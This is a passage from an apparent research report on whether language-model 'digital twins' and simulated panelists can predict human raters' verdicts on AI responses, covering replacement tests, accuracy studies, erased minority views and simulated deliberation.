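Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement, measured by alpha, is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model that gave random verdicts began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1. Many panels would not reach 0.2. If every case splits 60 to 40, and each side wins equally often, two random members disagree 48% of the time. Chance would produce 50% disagreement, so alpha is 0.04. Reaching 0.2 requires splits of about 72 to 28. Most of Omar and colleagues' datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below the threshold.

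The evidence that passing identifies good annotators also comes from tasks with correct answers. In the main simulations, each case had a true label. In a dataset of labeled photographs, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. A value-laden case has no true label, so a pass means only that the model's judgments fit in with the pool's.

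The pool's larger groups therefore dominate the result. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while a model that followed a much smaller group rarely did. They suggest running the test within each group. On the DICES safety ratings, four language models passed when all raters were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters.

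Another variant of the test also fails models that raise agreement by more than the allowance. A panel needs this check because a model that erases dissent makes the verdicts more uniform. In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, agreement was higher with the model than without it. But this stricter variant needs far more data. In simulations with 300 cases, a model that was exactly as reliable as the human annotators passed only 52% of the time.

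A developer can use either test to decide whether to let a shared model stand in for a typical member. For twins and personal reward models, the correlation across people and the share of the available gain are better guides.

### What to report

A report on simulated panelists should include at least:

1. How the developer recruited the members and chose the cases, how many verdicts are in each of the four cells, and which topics and near-duplicates the split kept apart.
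2. The exact language model, the date its training data end, the prompts, the records in each persona, and how many set-ups the developer tried.
3. Which test cases or verdicts were public before that date.
4. The score of every baseline on the same verdicts, separately for new cases, new members and whole held-out topics.
5. The correlation across people within each case, and the number of cases on which the model gave everyone the same prediction.
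6. The error in the predicted case averages.
7. The members' retest agreement, the time between the two verdicts, and the share of the available gain.
8. The Brier score and the calibration results by topic and group.
9. How often the wording or the order of the options changed verdicts, for the models and for the members.
10. If verdicts feed into a score, how the correlations between cases differ between members and models.
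11. For either replacement test, the agreement among the human members, the allowance and the reason for choosing it, and the results for each group.
12. Margins of error that treat members and cases as samples.

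## How closely simulated members have matched real ones

Few published tests report everything on this list, but two studies show what to expect from twins built on survey records. Peng and colleagues compared twins' answers to new questions with the answers of the people they simulate. Ahn and colleagues reanalyzed those results and three other datasets to see how much predictable information about individuals the models had missed. Other researchers report better results for policy choices and for groups.

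### Nineteen studies of people and their twins

The roughly 1,800 participants came from Twin-2K-500, so Peng and colleagues could give GPT-4.1 each person's answers to 500 earlier questions. The 19 studies covered subjects such as news sharing, luxury goods, privacy and hiring algorithms. Some repeated known experiments, but GPT-4.1 could not have learned the results of the new ones in training.

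The twins needed very little information about the people they simulated to reach an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. According to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a report on the version published in *Science Advances*, GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 with no personal information and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts. Peng and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between twins given only demographics and twins given the full record. GPT-4.1 therefore achieved about 88% of the twins' advantage over random answers without knowing anything about the person.

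The full record helped tell people apart. The correlation between twins and humans, computed across people for each outcome, averaged 0.197 with the full record and 0.145 with demographics alone. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes.

When most people give similar answers, a record can improve the correlation but leave accuracy almost unchanged. In one study, participants rated their lack of control. Twins built from demographics correlated with their humans at 0.105 and had an accuracy of 0.892. With full records, the correlation rose to 0.555, but accuracy rose only to 0.907. Any prediction near the usual answer was already close for most people, so ranking people more accurately hardly reduced the average error.

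The twins' answers also varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, a pattern called *under-dispersion*. The average twin answer differed from the average human answer by 0.352 standard deviations. Using the full record made the twins' averages no more accurate than using demographics.

### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth to a panel

Suppose a panel of 100 splits 60 to 40, and a well-calibrated model gives each member a probability of approving. The average prediction for the 60 who approved will exceed the average for the 40 who rejected by the square of the correlation between predictions and actual judgments. With a correlation of 0.2, the gap is 4 percentage points, so the approvers average 61.6% and the rejecters 57.6%. If the model reached the retest ceiling in Twin-2K-500, a squared correlation of 0.612, the approvers would average 84% and the rejecters 23%.

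The error in the averages could matter just as much. When a panel splits 60 to 40, the standard deviation of individual verdicts is 0.49. If the twins' error of 0.352 standard deviations also applied to these verdicts, their estimate of the panel's approval rate would typically be off by 17 percentage points, enough to reverse the decision.

Even so, predictions this rough can be useful when the alternative is to ask very few people. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' averages were about as accurate as the average answer of ten randomly chosen participants. Asking ten members about each of 100,000 comparisons would take a million verdicts. But the errors of random samples differ from case to case and largely cancel out over a big training set, while twins can make the same kind of error on every case, which adding more cases doesn't correct.

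### Subjects and people the twins predicted better

Peng and colleagues labeled the outcomes by subject and type, then estimated how each label related to the correlation. Twins matched differences between people more closely on questions about conflict, cooperation, personality, thinking skills and technology. They did worse on questions that were about politics, had a socially desirable answer, or asked people to judge content positively or negatively. Some of these comparisons rest on few outcomes, such as the 12 on politics and six on personality.

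The correlation was relatively high for technology, the domain of a panel that judges AI responses. But on average the twins were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than their humans were, and found online ad targeting less intrusive. The correlation does not measure this bias, because adding the same amount to every twin's answer would not change the correlation. A simulated panel could therefore reproduce some of the differences between members and still approve of too many AI responses.

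Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's training data may represent some of these groups better. A simpler explanation for moderates may be that they give more middling answers, so a model that predicts middling answers for everyone would be more accurate for them.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

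A low correlation might mean that people answer inconsistently or that the model misses something stable about them. Ahn and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by using the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500 to split individual deviations into a stable part and noise.

The stable part combines a member's general tendency to rate high or low with their opinion of the specific response. Suppose a response averages 60 out of 100 and one member gives it 75. If that member usually rates responses 4 points higher than others do, that tendency accounts for 4 of the 15 extra points. Another 8 might reflect something the member likes about this response in particular, and the remaining 3 might disappear if the member rated it again. Nobody can split a single rating this way, but repeated answers from many people show how much each part contributes overall.

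| Part of the individual deviations | Share of variance | Share of this part the twins recovered |
|---|---|---|
| General tendency to answer higher or lower | 6.4% | about a third |
| Stable response to the particular question | 54.8% | about 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | none, since it is unpredictable |

The first two rows add up to the retest ceiling of 61.2%, so most of what the twins missed was predictable in principle.

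Ahn and colleagues also measured how well a person's first answer predicted their second. It recovered only 58% of the question-specific part because the first answer also contained noise. With 54.8 units of question-specific signal and about 37.5 units of noise, one answer can recover only 54.8/(54.8 + 37.5), or 59%. The twins recovered about a sixth as much as the person's first answer did.

The question-specific part matters even more for a panel that compares pairs of responses, since a member's general strictness doesn't affect which one they choose. But the proportions come from 49 questions in one US sample and may be different for such a panel, whose members might judge AI responses more or less consistently than the participants answered those questions.

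### The case average against four sets of predictions

Ahn and colleagues compared models with the case average on four datasets: the 19 studies, Twin-2K-500, Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 predictions for a US election survey, and the predictions of a language model fine-tuned on social science experiments.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Case average's accuracy | Squared correlation with individual deviations |
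|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Experiments held out of fine-tuning | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The case average was more accurate every time, so a developer cannot infer from an accuracy of about 75 that a model captures how individual members differ. The same caution applies to the 85% figure for interview-based twins.

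The models' averages tracked human averages fairly well, with a correlation of 0.774 across 133 questions from the 19 studies. This is much more encouraging than the results for individuals when the goal is to rank responses by their general appeal.

### Richer personas, other models and fine-tuning

In the 19 studies, the twins matched individual deviations better when they were given more information about a person. The squared correlation was 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. Even with the full record, the twins missed most of the stable variation.

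In the same studies, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models scored between 2.19% and 3.44%, all below GPT-4.1. Instructions to reason step by step didn't improve on GPT-4.1's score either. Stronger models may still do better, but developers can't assume that general progress in AI will make twins more faithful.

Fine-tuning made predictions of individuals worse. In the 19 studies, Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 recovered 1.71 percentage points of question-specific variance, compared with 4.31 before fine-tuning. In Twin-2K-500, a smaller fine-tuned model recovered 0.52 points, compared with 5.67 before. The typical gap between predicted and human averages in the 19 studies also grew, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

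A model can match the overall distribution of answers well and still predict individual deviations poorly. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues report in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* that their best fine-tuned model came 36% closer to the distribution of human answers in unseen studies. When Ahn and colleagues scored a version of that model on individual deviations in the held-out studies, it reached 1.83%, hardly more than a general-purpose model without the fine-tuning.

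Fine-tuning could still help with a panel despite these results. Both versions that got worse had been trained on survey answers and experiments, whereas a panel could supply verdicts of the same kind the model would have to predict. The developer should check the effect of fine-tuning on averages, spread and individual deviations separately.

### Why a regression did better than the twins

The regression that Ahn and colleagues fitted to the same records beat the twins in both the 19 studies and Twin-2K-500. In Twin-2K-500, its squared correlation with individual deviations was 15.35%, compared with 5.28% for the twins. But the regression was trained on other people's answers to the question it was predicting, and a developer would not have those answers for new cases.

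Suppose the panel's records include a score for trust in doctors, and one case is about whether a chatbot should urge a user to seek medical advice. If 80 members have judged the case, a regression might show that those with high trust approve 20 percentage points more often, and the developer can use this to predict the verdicts of the other 20 members. Nobody has judged the new training comparisons, so the developer can't estimate the effect of trust in the same way. A twin has to infer the likely relationship from the text of the case and the member's record.

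Adding more people's answers improves a conventional model only up to a point. In Peng and colleagues' test, the conventional model needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 people. With demographics alone, its correlation never exceeded 0.18.

Peng and colleagues therefore doubt that any method can reach a correlation much above 0.3 with records like these. But the retest ceiling corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78, so people evidently have stable responses to particular questions that don't show up in their general records. Recording members' views on the subjects of the cases is likely to help more than adding another general personality test.

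### Better results on policy choices

The twins did much better when the question was closely related to something in the record. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about participants' own support for policies, they recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points of question-specific variance, or about a quarter. On 29 questions outside that task, they recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points, or less than 1%.

A likely reason is that the records include party and political ideology, which often correlate with support for particular policies. The models did best on the election survey in the four-dataset comparison, which fits this explanation. But Ahn and colleagues warn that their comparison cannot show whether the other records lacked relevant information or the model failed to use it.

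Peng and colleagues found especially low correlations on political questions. This may be partly because they included issues such as whether the government should regulate pricing practices, on which party and ideology may be weaker guides. The analysis also adjusted for other features of each question. A developer should expect good results on policy cases only where members' recorded views bear on the specific dispute.

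Gudiño-Rosero tested policy choices more directly, based on work published with Grandi and Hidalgo in 2024. The Brazilian volunteers compared proposals from the programs of the two main presidential candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. He fine-tuned language models on data from half of the volunteers, describing each person by age, education, political orientation and similar facts, and had the models predict the other half's choices. The best model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, was right 76.68% of the time. Three others scored about 70%.

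A simple baseline rule assumed that people always choose proposals from the candidate who shares their political orientation. The language models did better than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons, broken down by the volunteer's orientation and the source of the chosen proposal. The rule could not make a prediction when both proposals came from the same candidate's program, but the models were right between 65% and 77% of the time in those cases.

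The fine-tuned models clearly learned more than party loyalty, but part of what they learned may have been which proposals were popular with everyone. The test used new volunteers but 67 proposals the models had already seen, so the 76.68% figure is weak evidence of how well they would predict a known member's judgment on a new case. All the models were more accurate for liberal and college-educated volunteers than for others.

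The predictions helped most when the sample was small. Gudiño-Rosero calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its pairings in which people chose it, and compared the results from a sample with those from all 267 volunteers. Win rates from a random 5% of the volunteers, or about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predicted choices for some of the volunteers outside the sample raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

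### Predicting the answers of groups

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested 45 language models on how well they predict the distribution of a group's answers. They combined 20 datasets, covering opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and other tasks. The score for a question is based on

S = 100 × (1 − D(human, model) / D(human, even split)),

where D is the share of answers that would have to change for one distribution to match the other. If people split 80 to 20 and a model predicts 70 to 30, D is 0.10. For an even split it is 0.30, so the model scores 67. In practice, the denominator is an average over the whole dataset, because the formula fails when people really do split evenly.

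The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, scored 40.80, and ten models did worse than predicting an even split. Larger models generally did better, but more reasoning did not meaningfully improve scores. Scores also varied greatly among similar tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.7 on one set of Moral Machine dilemmas and −38.2 on another.

The most worrying finding for value-laden cases is that the training that turns a basic language model into a chatbot tends to make it worse at simulating people on questions that divide them. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after such training. It raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew. Above a normalized entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is a split of roughly 76 to 24, the training tended to lower scores. Questions that split 60 to 40 are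 in that range.

Models also predicted less accurately when asked about a particular group rather than the general population. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, then compared each model's score for a group with its score for the general population on the same question. Scores fell by an average of 9.91 points for groups defined by religious practice, 4.97 for political groups and 1.24 for groups defined by gender.

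Language models have done better at predicting the effects of experiments. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the US. GPT-4 simulated people's responses to each version of an experiment, and the difference between versions was the predicted effect. Across 469 effects, the predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies published after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization cannot explain it. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects.

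GPT-4 predicted the size of the effects less reliably. According to taz's *Der berechenbare Mensch*, it overestimated them about twofold, as human forecasters also tended to do. The correlation was lower for a second set of 606 effects from 15 very large studies, but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, avoided memorization by using studies whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. She asked models to forecast effects directly from the research plans. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, and the forecasts were substantially better than predicting no effect or the average effect of other studies. But some errors were much larger. The root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight, was about 0.15 standard deviations (a mean squared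 error of 0.0218), nearly three times the median error.

A developer could use such forecasts to choose which changes to a response are worth showing to the panel. For example, a model might predict that adding a warning raises approval by 10 points and that a softer tone raises it by 4. The ranking may be right even if the real effects are half as large. But the experiments compare group averages, so they don't show that a model can predict who would approve.

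### How far the evidence reaches verdicts on AI behavior

SimBench contains one direct test on AI behavior, the DICES dataset, in which people rated the safety of conversations with a chatbot. The five models with the best overall results scored between 75 and 80 on it, their highest scores on any of the 20 datasets. This is good evidence that language models can predict how a large pool of raters will split on whether AI output is safe.

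It is weaker evidence that they can predict a panel's disputes. The score compares a model only with an even split, so a model that predicts the usual balance of ratings for every conversation might also score well. The test pooled all the raters, and good results for the pool can hide poorer results for particular groups, as Omar and colleagues found with the same ratings. Many value-laden cases concern tone, neutrality or moral advice, on which people may disagree more than they do about safety.

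One of the 19 studies compared individuals with their twins on a task close to judging AI output. People and twins rated the creativity of ideas, some from humans and some from twins. The twins' ratings did not correlate significantly with those of their humans. When Peng and colleagues revealed the source of the ideas, people gave lower ratings to twins' ideas, and twins gave lower ratings to humans' ideas. If twins on a simulated panel had the same bias, they would favor the AI responses they were supposed to judge on the members' behalf. The developer should at least hide which responses came from an AI.

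LoRe, the personal reward model, provides stronger evidence about individuals. It predicted PRISM participants' choices between AI responses better than a shared model did, though the participants' choice of topics may explain part of the gain. A twin could draw on a broader record, but the survey results suggest that this helps only when the record is relevant to the case. The developer can compare twins and personal reward models directly by having both predict the same 3,200 held-out verdicts from the invented panel.

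## Whose views the models lose

A test that averages over all held-out verdicts can hide members whom every model gets wrong. If eight of the 100 members often disagree with the rest, a model can miss most of their dissents and still score well on average. Whether the developer can recover the lost views depends on how they disappeared.

### Four ways a view can disappear

Sometimes nobody on the panel holds the view. If 2% of the public holds a view, even a random panel of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them. Uneven recruitment makes such gaps more likely. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* reports that age is the main demographic divide over which AI models are best, and that unrepresentative samples typically hide this. Models fitted to a mostly young panel could pass every test on that panel and still misjudge what older people want. Simulating the missing people is risky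 because language models may be least accurate about them, so recruiting more people is safer. In *Simulating human well being with large language models*, which covered 64,000 people in 64 countries, four models made their largest errors in underrepresented countries.

Other people are on the panel but have given too few verdicts for a model to learn their views. Partial pooling then moves the model's predictions for them toward the panel's average, so the developer needs more verdicts from them.

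A twin can also replace a member's view with a stereotype. If the member's record contains nothing relevant to the case, the language model may fall back on what it associates with the member's party, religion or age. A longer record doesn't necessarily prevent this. According to DAPLab, a Columbia University lab that helped create Twin-2K-500, richer personas made simulated opinions more progressive.

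Finally, even when a model predicts some dissent, the developer may erase it by rounding every probability to the more likely verdict. This loss is the easiest to avoid, because the developer only has to keep the probabilities.

### Eight dissenters out of 100

Suppose that 92 members approve of a response and eight reject it. The eight have given few verdicts, so pooling gives each of them a 70% predicted chance of approving. The model gives each of the 92 a 94% chance. Every member is predicted to be more likely to approve than to reject, so rounding each prediction to the more likely verdict produces unanimous approval.

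If the developer draws each verdict at random from its probability instead, the expected number of rejections is

92 × 0.06 + 8 × 0.30 = 5.5 + 2.4 = 7.9.

The draws therefore restore about eight rejections, give or take three, but assign most of them to the wrong people. On average, 2.4 of the eight dissenters reject the response in the simulation, along with 5.5 members who actually approved it. The chance that all eight dissenters reject it is about 1 in 15,000.

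This matters if the eight have something in common. Suppose they share a religion and all reject ten similar cases. In the simulation, each rejects only about three, and most of the rejections come from other members. An objection from one religious group then looks like scattered disagreement. Adding up the probabilities instead of drawing verdicts removes the random variation but doesn't solve this problem.

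Sampling also cannot restore dissent that is missing from the probabilities. Suppose the eight belong to a group of 20 members, and the other 12 approved. If a language model stereotypes the group as nearly always approving and gives each member a 95% chance of approval, the draws produce one rejection on average instead of eight. If it stereotypes the group as hostile and gives each member a 30% chance of approval, the draws average 14 rejections, and rounding produces 20, which erases all 12 approvals.

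### An erased minority in a real survey

Pew Research Center compared the answers of people on its nationally representative US survey panel with those of their "twins", versions of them simulated by a language model. *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports the results for a January 2026 survey, in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 each simulated the same 6,700 people. On some questions that divided the real panelists, the GPT twins all gave the same answer. Among US adults, 69% were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 70% of the Opus twins and 100% of the GPT twins. All the GPT twins also said their political side had been losing more often than winning, which only 63% of adults believed.

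A likely explanation is that GPT-5.1 gave each twin the most probable answer, as language models can do when asked for one answer at a time. GPT-5.1 would then have done the rounding itself, before the developer saw any probabilities.

The average error over the whole survey, 13.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 11.4 for Opus, was a poor guide to errors on individual questions. Opus also made large errors. Only 25% of its twins agreed that most big issues have clear solutions, compared with 56% of adults and 57% of the GPT twins. A developer therefore has to check for missing minorities case by case, whichever language model runs the twins.

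### Misportrayed and flattened groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) distinguish two ways language models distort identity groups. A model *misportrays* a group when its answers resemble what outsiders think of the group more than what members think. It *flattens* a group when its answers vary less than the members' answers do. Wang and colleagues argue that both problems follow from how language models learn. Writers seldom state their own identity, so text that mentions an identity often comes from outsiders. Training also rewards likely answers over less common ones.

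Researchers have found flattening in many later tests and some earlier ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) describes it as a consistent finding of research on simulated samples.

An earlier paper, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), introduced OpinionQA, a benchmark that compares models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of US demographic groups. The models' views differed substantially from those of the groups, even when the prompt told the model to answer as a member of the group. The models reflected the views of people over 65 and of widowed people especially poorly.

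Those models are now several generations old, and older people no longer stand out in the same way. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), the Opus twins' errors on three surveys averaged 12.8 points for people aged 65 and over and 13.1 points for those under 30. But the two tests are not equivalent, because Pew's twins had detailed profiles of the people they simulated.

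### Which groups Pew's twins predicted worst

The average error was 12.4 points for all adults, but 16.1 for Republicans and people who lean Republican, 15.1 for Black adults and 13.6 for people who had not attended college. It was 11.9 for college graduates. The twins were also especially inaccurate for people who rarely or never use the internet. The difference by education resembles that in the 19-study comparison, in which twins were more accurate for people with more education.

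The error for Democrats was 13.6 points, and both parties' errors were larger than the error for the whole population. This can happen when a model overestimates support in one party and underestimates it in the other, because the errors partly cancel in the total.

The twins also understated dissent within a party. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), 72% of Republicans and Republican leaners approved of President Trump's performance in January 2026, and 69% did in April. Among their twins, 88% approved both times. Opus may have lacked information about the latest decline, but this does not easily explain the whole error, because the highest Republican approval in Pew's polls since the start of 2025 was 84%.

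### Simulated publics that are too consistent

A simulated public can get the averages right and still leave out people whose opinions don't fit a standard pattern. Bang and colleagues looked for this problem in three US surveys. They gave language models each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, then compared how the simulated and human answers related to one another.

In the simulated publics, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among humans. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among humans, and the spread of answers within each party was 41% to 91% of the human spread. GPT-6.1-Sol, the only closed model in the test, was the most extreme on all these measures, but it answered all of a persona's questions at once,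 which may have made its answers more uniform.

If party explained 5% of the variation in a panel's verdicts, the same inflation would raise that figure to between 13% and 38%. A conservative member might usually want chatbots to be cautious but think they should discuss drug use frankly. Her twin would tend to favor caution on drugs as well. The simulated panel might still have the right number of conservatives and the right approval rate among them, but it would lose this member's unusual combination of views.

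Researchers have tried to add variety by raising the temperature (a setting that makes a language model's output more random), telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or giving each persona a life story. Bang and colleagues found that these remedies reduced the correlations by making each persona answer more randomly. The personas departed from their party's line at random, not because they had lasting views of their own. When one of the surveys asked people the same questions twice, ten days apart, 8.1% of their answers moved to the other side of the scale. With Qwen, an open model, 14.9% to 18.1% of the personas' answers changed sides between two independent draws.

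Bang and colleagues propose giving each persona stable differences from others in its party. A program draws the persona's level of political engagement, its priorities among six values such as tradition and security, and its departures from the party line on particular issues. It gives less engaged personas more of these departures, because political scientists have found that less engaged citizens form opinions issue by issue. The program also sharpens each persona's probabilities so that its answers are more consistent, and adjusts the totals to match published results for the population and each party.

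Bang and colleagues' method reduced the correlation between Qwen's answers on unrelated issues from 1.73 to 1.10 times the human level on the survey they used to develop it. The personas' answers were 95% as consistent as people's. When methods were compared at the same level of consistency, theirs reproduced the human correlations best with both open models on all three surveys.

The method does not fully solve the problem. With Qwen, the error in the correlations was still 1.68, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people. The personas also overreacted to news stories that framed an issue in a particular way. These stories moved real people's answers by 0.10 standard deviations on average, but moved the answers of Qwen's personas by 0.39 to 0.48 with the method and 0.64 without it. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the method did worse than a plain demographic persona when both had been adjusted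 to match each party's results.

A more basic limitation for a panel is that the program draws a persona's departures from the party line at random, without using the person's answers. A persona may disagree with its party about taxes when the person it stands for disagrees about abortion. So the method can restore a realistic amount of independent thinking without restoring any member's actual views. A developer who has members' past verdicts can put their real departures into the personas instead, and test whether the twins predict new ones.

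### When simulated parties come out too similar

Verasight, a polling firm, found the opposite distortion. Its results need some caution because it sells surveys of human panels and would benefit commercially if simulated respondents failed. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes a system that drew 1,000 people from US census records and used statistical models to assign them a party, an ideology and a past vote. GPT-5.4 then gave the probability of each answer to 16 questions.

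The average error was 6.6 points for the whole population, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulated Democrats leaned too little to the left, and the simulated Republicans too little to the right. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

The difference in method may explain why Verasight's parties were too similar and those of Bang and colleagues were too far apart. Bang and colleagues gave the models people's real party and ideology. Verasight's system had to guess these facts, and wrong guesses would mix people with different views under the same party label. A developer should measure the direction of the error rather than assume that a stereotype always exaggerates the differences between groups.

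In an earlier Verasight experiment, GPT-4o-mini was given the demographics and party of 1,500 real respondents and answered as each of them. Its errors averaged roughly 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents and reached 30 points for some small groups. On a question about housing rules, the model almost never answered "don't know". If a panel lets members abstain, the developer should check that simulated members abstain about as often as real ones.

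### The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework

CIP designed its evaluation framework to find out which populations language models represent badly. The data come from Global Dialogues, a series of online deliberations about AI. According to Agnew, CIP's research director, one takes place every two months, with participants from over 70 countries.

The test gives a language model a group's demographic profile and some of its earlier answers. For example, the test might describe young urban women in the US and state that 70% of them found emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable. The model then predicts what share of the group chose each answer to a new question, such as whether emotional bonds with chatbots are acceptable. The score depends on how close the predicted shares are to the real ones. CIP also wants to know whether models predict better with more information about a group, and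 whether they predict all populations equally well.

CIP's announcement does not specify how to measure the distance between the two distributions. It gives no results either, so it provides no evidence about which populations models predict worst. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that CIP had shared the framework through a series of posts rather than a technical paper.

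Any such score will be unreliable for small groups. Agnew cites questions that about 1,000 people answered. If they were spread evenly over 70 countries, each country would have about 15. If a country were evenly split on a question, the share of its respondents giving one of the two answers would fall between 37% and 63% about two-thirds of the time. Dividing each country by age and gender would leave only a few people per group. A ranking of the worst-predicted groups could then consist mostly of the smallest ones.

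The framework also tests predictions for groups, so a good score would not show that a twin can identify the dissenters within one.

### Checks by group and by member

For every group that matters to the panel, the developer should report the average error on held-out cases and its direction. A simple measure of spread is how often two randomly chosen members of the group disagree. In Pew's January survey, two random Republicans would disagree on whether they approved of Trump about 40% of the time, compared with about 21% for two of their twins.

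Errors can cancel within a group as well as between groups. If a model overestimates approval by 10 points among older women and underestimates it by 10 among the same number of older men, its average error for older members is zero. The developer should also check combinations of traits, such as age and gender. If the panel has 12 older women, the sample size for that check is 12 people, however many verdicts they give. For a combination shared by only two or three members, the developer can only examine how well the model predicts each of them.

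Models can be similarly accurate across demographic groups and still represent dissenters poorly. Jia and colleagues found no large differences in accuracy by gender, age or household stage among their Dutch personas, but accuracy was lowest for people with rare patterns of answers. The personas also failed to reproduce the clusters of people who gave similar answers. On a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no better than chance, the best result on the recurring questionnaires was 0.13, and most were 0.

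To check for this, the developer can use the 160 fitting cases to find the members who most often disagree with the majority of their own group, then score the models on those members' held-out verdicts. Selecting the dissenting verdicts from the held-out cases would be misleading, because even a well-calibrated model gives low probabilities to rare verdicts and would score badly on a set of only those.

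The developer should also set a minimum accuracy below which a member is not simulated. There is no agreed value, and eWEEK notes that there is no shared standard for what counts as representative enough. Suppose the minimum is 65% and each member has only 40 held-out verdicts. The test would then wrongly exclude about 5% of members for whom the model's true accuracy is 75%. The developer can reduce this risk by dividing the 200 cases into five sets and refitting the models five times, each time holding out a different set. This uses every verdict once as a test and lowers the chance of a wrong exclusion to well below 1%.

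A high minimum is also risky because the members who fail it are likely to be the ones who disagree most with everyone else. If the eight dissenters fail and the developer drops them, the remaining 92 members approve unanimously. The developer should keep the eight on the panel, collect more judgments from them directly, and record each verdict as missing until the member gives it.

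## Simulating deliberation and changes of mind

If the eight dissenters stay on the panel, they may persuade other members in a discussion, or the others may persuade them. The models described so far can't predict either outcome, because they learned only from first views. A developer who wants the panel's considered views can attempt three different tasks, each of which needs different data:

- *Predicting the verdict a member would give after a real discussion.* The developer needs verdicts that members gave after real discussions, and preferably their earlier verdicts on the same cases.
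- *Simulating the discussion itself*, with language-model agents that stand for the members and argue with one another. To test the simulation, the developer needs records of real discussions, each participant's views before and after, and the views of similar people who did not discuss.
- *Letting an agent deliberate for a person who has instructed it.* The developer needs the person's instructions, permission to act on them, and a way for the person to check what the agent did.

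### Training on verdicts given after discussion

A developer can predict considered verdicts without simulating discussion by training a model directly on the verdicts members give after discussing cases, as with first views. Suppose the invented panel's members meet in groups of ten, discuss 40 of the 200 cases for 20 minutes each, and then judge those cases again in private. The discussions take each member 13 hours and 20 minutes, four times as long as judging all 200 cases alone, and the panel produces 4,000 new verdicts.

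Since 4,000 verdicts are few, it makes sense to start from a model of first views and estimate only how discussion changes them. A simple version is

log-odds after discussion = a + b × log-odds before discussion,

with a and b fitted for each type of case. A positive a means that discussion moves members toward approval, and a b above 1 means that it hardens their views. If a member has a 60% chance of approving at first, and a is −0.8 and b is 1 for that type of case, the chance after discussion is 40%.

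The developer should test the model using predicted first verdicts, because it will have to work from them on new training comparisons. The developer should also hold out whole discussions, because the 4,000 verdicts come from only 400 discussions and the ten people in each one heard the same arguments. Finally, if 15% of verdicts change when members judge again without a discussion and 20% change after one, the discussion may explain only a small part of the change. Some members should therefore read the same material and judge again without meeting.

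A simulated discussion would save the members those 13 hours, but only if it changed opinions in the way a real one does.

### Debates among simulated Korean citizens

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this with six language models. To check first whether the agents held realistic opinions before any debate, they gave the models 640 personas of Korean citizens, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and asked each persona to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys.

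The average gap between the personas' answers and the survey results was 31 percentage points for GPT-6-sol, the main model in the study, and between 23 and 31 points for the others. For example, nearly all of GPT-6-sol's personas preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of people surveyed. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one demographic group favoring a position more than another, the personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51. Adding a detailed life story to the demographic facts didn't reduce the average gap.

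To study the debates separately from this problem, Jang and colleagues had six agents debate, three on each side. In each of three rounds, every agent received the transcript so far and added one short statement. The agents also gave their positions in a private survey before the debate and after each round, and these answers never entered the transcript. An agent counted as having changed its mind if its survey answer changed.

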